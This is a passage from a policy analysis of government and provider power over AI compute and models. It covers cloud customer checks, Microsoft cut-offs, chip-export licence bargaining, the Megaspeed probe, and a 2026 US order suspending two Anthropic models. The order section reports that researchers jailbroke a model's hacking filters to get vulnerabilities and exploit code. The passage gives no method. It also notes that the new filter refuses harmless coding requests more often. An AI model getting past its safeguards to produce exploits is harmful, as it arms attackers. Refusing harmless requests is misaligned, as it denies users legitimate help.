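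### Providers that compete with their customers

Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent compute to AI developers and also build their own models. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which found that such deals can give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get.

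Cloud providers could learn more from a customer check than from their billing data. To write the report that Commerce proposed, a provider would have needed the planned completion date of the training run and the developer's record of security incidents. Google would have had a legal reason to ask a foreign competitor that uses its cloud when the competitor's next model would be ready. One of the proposal's examples was an American company that invests in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits and then has to report the training run those credits help pay for.

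A provider could also use its customer checks as a pretext for refusing a customer. Commerce wanted each provider to design its own checks according to risk, which is sensible for companies of very different sizes but would make a pretext easy to find. A provider could ask a competitor for more documents than it asks of others, or delay the competitor's account for weeks while claiming to verify the owners. The competitor would have trouble proving the real reason.

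There seems to be no public case of a cloud company doing this. The nearest example involved access to a model rather than to chips. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding company. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and cited a shortage of compute. Anthropic did not need a security rule to cut this access, but such a rule would have given it a more respectable reason.

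### Three cut-offs at Microsoft

Microsoft stopped or restricted services to three prominent customers in 2025, the first two because of sanctions and the third under its own terms of service. None of these cases resulted from AI rules, but they are the best evidence of what happens when a large provider withdraws a service. In June 2026, cloud providers also withdrew Anthropic's models after a US government order.

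In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigations of Israel. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of a sanctioned official but said that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. It is therefore unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

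Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data even though it had paid for its licences, and that neither US nor Indian law required this. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July and Nayara dropped the case, so the court never ruled on whether Microsoft had read the EU sanctions correctly.

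In the third case, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company ordered an outside review. On 25 September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft said the review had relied on the company's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

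Many people who object to Khan's cut-off will approve of Unit 8200's, but Microsoft had much the same power in both cases. All three customers could replace the service fairly quickly: Khan got a new email account, Nayara turned to an Indian email provider, and Unit 8200 could look to another cloud company. An AI developer in the middle of a large training run would find this much harder, because few companies have thousands of suitable chips free at short notice.

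### What banks do with the same duty

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. Many go further than the law requires, closing accounts or refusing whole groups of customers instead of judging each one, which is known as de-risking. In a 2017 study, *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, the Charity & Security Network found that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with their banks, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts.

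Banks turn customers away partly for fear of punishment, but the US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) concluded that profit was the main factor, because some customers bring in less money than it costs to check them. Cloud companies would face similar incentives. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that wilfully broke the rules risked a $1 million fine, and an individual up to 20 years in prison. The proposal set no penalty for turning away an honest customer. A start-up from a country that looked risky would probably have been refused first, since a provider loses little by turning it away. A large developer brings in enough revenue to be worth checking, but a provider might still refuse one that it doesn't want as a competitor.

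### Limiting what providers and governments can do

Size thresholds prevent most of the harm to small customers. The November 2026 rule shows that a government can write one, and it would make sense to apply it to identity checks as well as training reports. The legislature should set the threshold, or at least require public comment before an agency lowers it. A developer can stay below the threshold at each of several providers, so somebody has to add up the totals. Each provider could report only a customer's identity and chip-hours to a neutral body, once the chip-hours passed, say, a quarter of the threshold. This would still build a partial central list, so there is a trade-off between catching evasion and limiting surveillance.

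Providers and officials can measure the size of a training run without reading a customer's data, so a rule could require a warrant before anyone inspects training data, code or model weights. US investigators generally already need a warrant to get the contents of stored emails from a provider. Bernabei and colleagues would let regulators use checks built into chips to collect either snapshots of a model's weights or a signal that training has passed a compute threshold. The signal is much safer, since anyone who obtains the final weights can run the model.

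Cloud companies could separate the staff who check customers from those who build and sell AI models, as banks separate departments with information barriers. Outside auditors would have to test this, because a customer cannot see who reads its file. It would be better still for the developer to send its completion date and security record straight to the regulator, so that the provider never holds them and confirms only the customer's identity and the number of chip-hours.

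Customers should get written reasons and a chance to appeal before a provider cuts off their service, unless waiting would be dangerous. Nayara had at most four days between the sanctions and the suspension. The 180 days in the 2024 proposal would have given a customer time to go to court or find another provider, but that is too slow to stop a dangerous training run. One compromise would let the government pause a run immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within days. Providers can also promise to resist, as Microsoft did in April 2025 when it said it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise seems to cover a general shutdown better than sanctions on a single official.

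The last protection is a right to take data out. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, cloud customers can switch provider with at most two months' notice and must then have at least 30 days to retrieve their data. The law is mainly for customers who choose to leave, so legislators would need to extend it to customers who are cut off. An AI developer that was cut off could then keep its model, because the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes, which a fast connection can transfer in half an hour. But its training run would still stop, and replacing ten thousand rented chips could take months.

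## US chip-export licences as a bargaining tool

An export licence takes effect earlier than a cloud cut-off because it determines whether a foreign buyer gets the chips at all. In 2025 the US government began openly asking for something in return for licences.

### What the law leaves to Commerce

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department decides which goods need a licence, for which countries and buyers, and rules on each application. It can act on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The Act's text, in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, sets a non-binding goal of 30 days for most decisions and entitles applicants to know why Commerce refused them. The applicant is usually the seller, so a Malaysian buyer that never receives its chips has no such right. The Act also bars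 Commerce from charging a fee in connection with an application, which became important in 2025.

Most licence requirements come from published rules that apply to every exporter, but Commerce can impose one on a single company by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Act allows this for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

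A letter can take effect the day it arrives, which stops buyers from stockpiling while officials draft a rule. In August 2022 Nvidia received one covering its A100 and H100 chips, about six weeks before Commerce published a general rule. The public learned of it because Nvidia has to tell shareholders about large risks to its sales. A privately owned company could have kept the letter secret. Secrecy also lets an official burden one firm and spare its competitor without explaining why. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models probably rested on the same Act.

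A company has little chance of overturning a licensing decision in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from ordinary court challenges. The Chip Security Act would borrow this exemption. The same provision, available on GovInfo, also exempts Commerce from the usual rules on public comment and formal hearings, except for civil penalties. A company facing a fine therefore gets a hearing, while one that loses billions of dollars in sales to a new licence requirement does not. Judges can usually still hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, so an unlawful demand for money is easier to challenge than a poor judgement about security.

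According to a National Academies Press volume, an earlier law, the Export Administration Act of 1979, already included this protection from the courts and was the only major export-control statute to do so. Repealing the protection would not restore every safeguard, because general administrative law separately exempts "foreign affairs functions" from public comment. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a notice claiming this exemption for trade. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the courts would decide how far the exemption reached.

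### From performance limits to country quotas

The US Commerce Department's October 2022 rule limited the performance of chips that companies could send to China without a licence. The department said China was using advanced chips for military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and for human rights abuses. The US government asked for nothing in return for licences, since it meant to refuse most applications. The limits were public, so Nvidia designed slower chips that met them. The department tightened the rule in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20.

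In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with its AI diffusion rule, which Morrison Foerster describes as a tiered, worldwide licensing framework. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused licences. About 120 countries in between, including Poland, Switzerland and India, each faced a national cap, which a White House fact sheet put at around 50,000 advanced chips. The administration said it wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the most capable AI systems in the US and friendly countries.

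The caps gave the US government something to bargain with. Another government could double its cap by signing an agreement that aligned its policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. The first two relate to smuggling, but it is hard to see how clean energy does.

In May 2025, days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. But the department did not formally repeal most of it until 19 November 2026. For 18 months exporters had to rely on an official promise of non-enforcement, and Morrison Foerster reports that it was unclear which parts of the rule remained valid.

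Countries such as the United Arab Emirates already needed licences under earlier rules, and after the Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule, they negotiated for those licences individually. In the week of the withdrawal, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those they would build at home with American chips. Published quotas are intrusive, but a country can learn much more from them about what it and its neighbours may buy than it can from private negotiations.

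### Fifteen per cent of H20 sales

Nvidia's H20 chip has about 14% of the computing throughput of its H100, according to an estimate in Mobile World Live. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely (Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The government's stated reason was that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. This worry was plausible. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that China's Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of existing controls. The requirement left Nvidia with stock it could not sell, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge (*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of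 Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report).

Three months later the government changed course. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters that H20 sales were part of a deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Commerce granted licences, and officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The plan also covered Nvidia's rival AMD, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a model for other companies hoping to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

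The arrangement brought the government little money, if any. In late August Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that the government had published no regulation requiring the 15 per cent payment, Fortune reported. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the licences, according to a filing quoted in Capital Brief. It had estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in a quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $60 million worth under the licences, according to its annual report, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged purchases. Fifteen per cent of that is about $9 million, and there seems to be no public record of the government collecting it.

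The payment might well have been illegal. Under the Act, "no fee may be charged" in connection with an application, though the government could answer that a share of later sales is not a fee for considering an application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, but that might not have covered Nvidia's chips, which come from factories in Taiwan and could have gone straight to China. No court has ruled on either argument. Nvidia warned shareholders that a request for a percentage of its revenue could lead to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay, but it had little reason to sue because it wanted the licences.

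### Twenty-five per cent on the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 matches the H100 in computing throughput and has more memory. The Commerce Department published conditions in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to show adequate security and could not use them for military purposes. Nvidia had to certify that American customers had enough supply, and it could ship no more than half as many H200s to China as it sold in the United States.

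Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology while Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The government had found a firmer legal basis for its share. According to Nvidia's annual report, the licence required the chips to be inspected in the United States, so they would incur a 25% tariff on entry. Technopolis News describes this route as a way to collect the money. The inspection could also serve security by confirming that a shipment matched its licence, but inspectors could have done that in Taiwan without creating a taxable import.

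China's government also had to approve each sale. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, although the United States had licensed more buyers. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Each company reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Beijing could therefore hold up a sale that Washington had approved, which limited what Washington could ask for in return.

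Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, brought Nvidia less than $0.9 billion from China in the quarter to late July, according to a company filing. Revenue from those sales rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion would come to about $600 million, or less if customs officers valued the chips below their sale price. On 17 November 2026, Kress told analysts that Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

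A government that earns money from each sale has less reason to examine it closely. Three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Faster approvals alone would not prove that staff overlooked a risk.

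### Priority for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Before selling these chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a chipmaker would have had to certify that American buyers had been able to buy them first and that the sale would not delay American orders. The bill's backers argued that scarce chips should strengthen American AI companies rather than Chinese ones. The Senate included it in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. It has apparently not passed since, though Commerce's January conditions for the H200 had a similar aim.

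Export law has favoured domestic buyers before, as when the 1979 Act allowed controls to protect commodities in short supply at home. But the largest cloud companies place the largest orders for AI chips, so they would gain most from a right to buy first. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported the bill. Nvidia opposed it, saying the company never deprived American customers in order to serve others. Unless lawmakers reserved some chips for small buyers such as universities, a rule like this could further strengthen the five American companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

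### The rules in December 2026

Exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The rule of 19 November 2026, which also restricts remote access, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason for adding these countries was the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule kept the diffusion rule's provision applying US controls worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology. A shipment from Taiwan to Brazil can therefore need a US licence.

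In the five added countries, qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States do not need a licence, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Commerce may well find American companies easier to supervise. But a Malaysian cloud company that has to wait for a licence will struggle to compete with an Amazon data centre that needs none, and Malaysia's government now has a reason to offer Washington something for a similar exemption. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

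### Nvidia and the Megaspeed inquiry

Companies can also try to influence the officials who license them. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in one quarter depended on Commerce Department decisions, so the company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the department. An investigation into one of its customers, the Singaporean data-centre company Megaspeed, has raised the question of whether Nvidia also influenced enforcement.

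The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official account of the Megaspeed case. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible breaches of export controls. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, US agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

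Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had called Kessler in late summer 2025, reportedly to find out whether the Bureau of Industry and Security had been involved in Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive. After the call, the bureau's staff faced limits on their investigation and had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler, according to a summary by Yildirim (2026), *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe*. The Justice Department eventually asked the bureau to pause its case.

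*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a different account from the New York Times. In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents on the case to say that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler replied by telling them to handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case.

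Commerce says it has been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The joint statement says that some public reporting was inaccurate and describes the Justice Department's role as following from the June inspection. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Teter had not known certain facts about the Megaspeed executive that emerged later. Trump, defending Lutnick on 16 November, said "He might have delayed it", apparently referring to action against Megaspeed. As of 1 December there were no public charges.

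Most of the allegations come from unnamed officials, and innocent explanations are plausible. A company that receives a request for records normally responds through its lawyers, and an agency may pause its work to avoid interfering with a criminal case. The reported order to send every request through Kessler would be harder to justify, because Kessler also oversaw the bureau that licenses Nvidia's exports. Also in August 2025, Commerce granted the H20 licences. No public evidence connects the licences to the handling of the requests, but putting the same official in charge of both made suspicion of a link almost unavoidable.

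The Republican chairs of three House committees sought a closed briefing from Huang in early November. Senior Democrats on two other committees have since opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). Democrats are also examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce affected the Megaspeed case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which will give them the power to demand documents.

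### Whether this is ordinary statecraft

A complete ban on bargaining with chip controls would be a mistake. Governments have long traded access to their markets for things they want, and Congress included foreign policy in the Act as a ground for controls. In the H20 case, the chip was far weaker than Nvidia's best, and American factories, including weapons makers, needed Chinese magnets. The government might also one day want to offer China chips in exchange for concessions on AI itself, such as inspections of Chinese data centres, and it could not do so if it could never relax a control.

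This defence is much stronger for the magnets than for the share of Nvidia's revenue. The magnets had a security value that officials could weigh against the risk of a Chinese supercomputer. The revenue share did not reduce that risk, and it gave the government a financial interest in Nvidia selling more of the chips the government had called dangerous. If officials had decided by August that the H20 was harmless, they could have dropped the licence requirement instead of taking a share of the revenue.

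Trading licences for money also makes the controls harder to enforce abroad. When the United States asks Malaysia to help stop smuggling, Malaysian officials may wonder whether the rule will survive the next trade deal. At home, a company that needs licences has a reason not to criticise the government, even if nobody threatens it. An American chipmaker has little leverage over the US government, whereas a foreign government can retaliate, as China did with magnets.

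### Legal limits on licence bargaining

Congress could require Commerce to publish the criteria for its licensing decisions, such as a chip's performance and the risk that the buyer will pass it on. The January 2026 conditions for the H200 show that Commerce can do this. An is-informed letter could stay private for, say, 60 days and then lapse unless Commerce turned it into a published rule. Commerce could still act quickly, but with that limit the H20 requirement would have become a public rule by June 2025, and Commerce would have had to explain in August what had changed.

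The ban on fees could cover any payment, revenue share or investment that an official demands in return for a licence. To include the H200 arrangement, it would also have to cover tariffs that apply only because a licence requires goods to pass through the United States. A company that wants a licence is unlikely to sue, so Congress would need to let someone else enforce the ban, such as a competitor or an inspector general. The ban should still allow security commitments, including inspections and limits on resale.

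Officials who decide licences or supervise investigations could log every contact with the companies they regulate, including the date, people involved and subject. Congress could see the log immediately and the public after a delay. If companies had to keep matching logs, an official could not easily leave out an awkward call. A log would help Congress establish when Teter and Kessler spoke and whether limits on staff followed, though it would not have stopped Teter from contacting Kessler. Another safeguard would be to bar anyone who oversees a company's licences from directing an investigation involving that company.

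The Act already requires an annual report to Congress on licensing times, changes to the rules and enforcement. The president must also notify two committees before amending the export regulations. A private letter does not amend the regulations, so Commerce can apparently send one without notifying Congress. Lawmakers could require a copy of each letter within days, and a record of anything the government received in exchange for a licence. The senior minority member of a relevant committee can already request licensing information, which is useful when the president's party controls Congress.

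Congress could also restore a narrow form of court review. A judge, in a closed hearing if necessary, could ask whether Commerce had followed its published criteria and had a security reason for treating companies differently. The judge would not have to decide how dangerous a chip was. Court review would mainly help American exporters, because a foreign buyer might still have no right to sue.

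## The June 2026 US order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic the kind of private letter it sends to chipmakers, this time about two of Anthropic's models. Within hours, people around the world lost a service they were already using. Letters to chipmakers, by contrast, stop future sales but leave customers with the chips they already have.

### From release to shut-off

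On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters that block requests resembling hacking. A jailbreak is a way of getting past such filters.

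Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, found a jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026).

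Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. They had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Officials quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and did not promise to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government gave the company 90 minutes, starting at 1 p.m., to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but no details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

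In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed an individual licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, apart from lawful permanent residents, so it applied to some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

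Customers who used the models through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds also lost access. There seems to be no public account of whether the cloud companies received their own instructions or Anthropic withdrew the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a company could itself breach export rules if its internal tools passed foreign employees' requests to a controlled model.

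### How Commerce lifted the order

Commerce eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5, and the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For the next four days, the US government chose by name which organisations could use one of the strongest tools for defending software. Fable 5 remained unavailable to all customers.

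On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Access began to return the next day, though Anthropic gave no date for restoring it on the three large clouds. DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new filter. It says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

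The same day, Anthropic published commitments to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff to work with government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government research. It is unclear which of these Commerce required. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and may have offered some of these commitments anyway, but it could not easily refuse while its newest models were switched off. The statutory ban on licence fees would probably not cover the compute allocation, because the ban applies to licence applications and Commerce had dropped the licence requirement.

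### The chip authority applied to a model

The order did not mention chips, but it relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce also uses to restrict chip sales. It was also the first time the US government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Most people who use a large model are using chips in someone else's data centre, so an order to stop serving them works much like an order to switch those chips off, and it needs no special hardware.

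Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, so approving a single shipment of chips can take more consultation than withdrawing a model worldwide. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, which Commerce has apparently not published.

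Parts of the order's legal basis were weak. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that chatting with a model qualifies. Users see the model's answers but never its weights or source code, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it. One provision Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries including China and Russia, yet the order also covered Canadians and Germans.

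Commerce's best argument may be that a competitor could distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. That risk is real, but the rules on ordinary software make the argument harder to make. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The House would also have had little need to pass the Remote Access Security Act if remote use already counted as an export.

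On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any judge had ruled on them, so it can still claim the same power.

Kessler has made clear that his bureau might use this power. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers show the government their models up to 30 days before release. When asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that could lose its main product within a day is unlikely to see the system as voluntary.

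### A hurried response or a targeted one

*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, calls the order a "kneejerk response" to the reported jailbreak and says the administration used the only tool it had. Three facts support this reading: the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. Just Security similarly suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue private orders against single companies. There may have been a second security concern, since Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported worries about Chinese access to Mythos.

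The danger is disputed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic says weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. It also says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the order was a mistake, but that does not show bad faith. Officials who had heard about the jailbreak a day earlier may not have known what other models could do.

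It is harder to explain why the order applied only to Anthropic. Jassy had raised concerns about every leading developer, but according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) takes its title from an administration official's comment about Anthropic. The official accused the company of releasing Fable 5 despite knowing that a jailbreak could happen, but Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. OpenAI was also under pressure that month, when it had to put a model through government reviews that it called unsustainable.

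Anthropic was already fighting the government in court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

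The courts have since split over the designation, which the Pentagon made under two different laws:

- On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The judge noted that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its models because they were essential to national security.
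- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

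Neither court examined the June order. The California ruling makes it more plausible that officials singled Anthropic out, because the court found that the president and a cabinet member had punished the company for its speech less than four months earlier. But the Treasury and Commerce departments led the response in June, not the Pentagon, and Sacks denied any link to the earlier dispute, according to Fortune (2026). Both explanations may be partly right, since officials who distrusted Anthropic could have taken a real warning more seriously than one about another company, or given Anthropic less time to answer it. The public evidence does not show which motive mattered more.

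### Europe's request for guarantees

European governments and companies worried less about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon than about their own access. Reiners thinks they exaggerate the danger of a deliberate "kill switch", because the US government could pressure allies in ways that did less damage to its own most profitable companies. That is a good reason to doubt that the US would deliberately cut off allies to coerce them, but an order issued in haste would still leave a European bank without its AI model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the administration's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" remove the best American models from foreign use (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

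The European Union asked for assurances almost immediately. In late June it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance meant to build an AI supply chain independent of China. Reiners reports that the EU received informal guarantees that it would not have to copy US chip export controls. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration, his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, which he did not get. The same month, the G7 discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to American models.

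An informal promise would have given customers little protection anyway, since Commerce could still send a letter that took effect the same day. A published rule guaranteeing existing customers in allied countries a minimum notice period, except in emergencies, would protect them better. European customers can also protect themselves by using models whose weights anyone can download, because no foreign government can withdraw a copy that a company runs on its own chips. Many of the best such models are Chinese, and Reiners expects their low prices and independence from US providers to attract European buyers. The order could therefore push some customers towards China, which US export controls aim to hold back.

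Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June 2026, so Americans lost access to the models too, and an American company soon sued to get it back. This gave Europeans some accidental protection. Better identity checks would let a provider comply with such an order without harming its domestic customers, which would make it politically easier for the US government to cut off foreigners, or the citizens of one country.

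### What written reasons, a time limit and a judge would have changed

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had written that this power should depend on a third-party assessment and come with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic later drafted its own bill on the subject.

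Suppose Congress had already let Commerce suspend a model immediately, but only if Commerce gave the developer written reasons, renewed the order every seven days and defended it before a judge within the first week.

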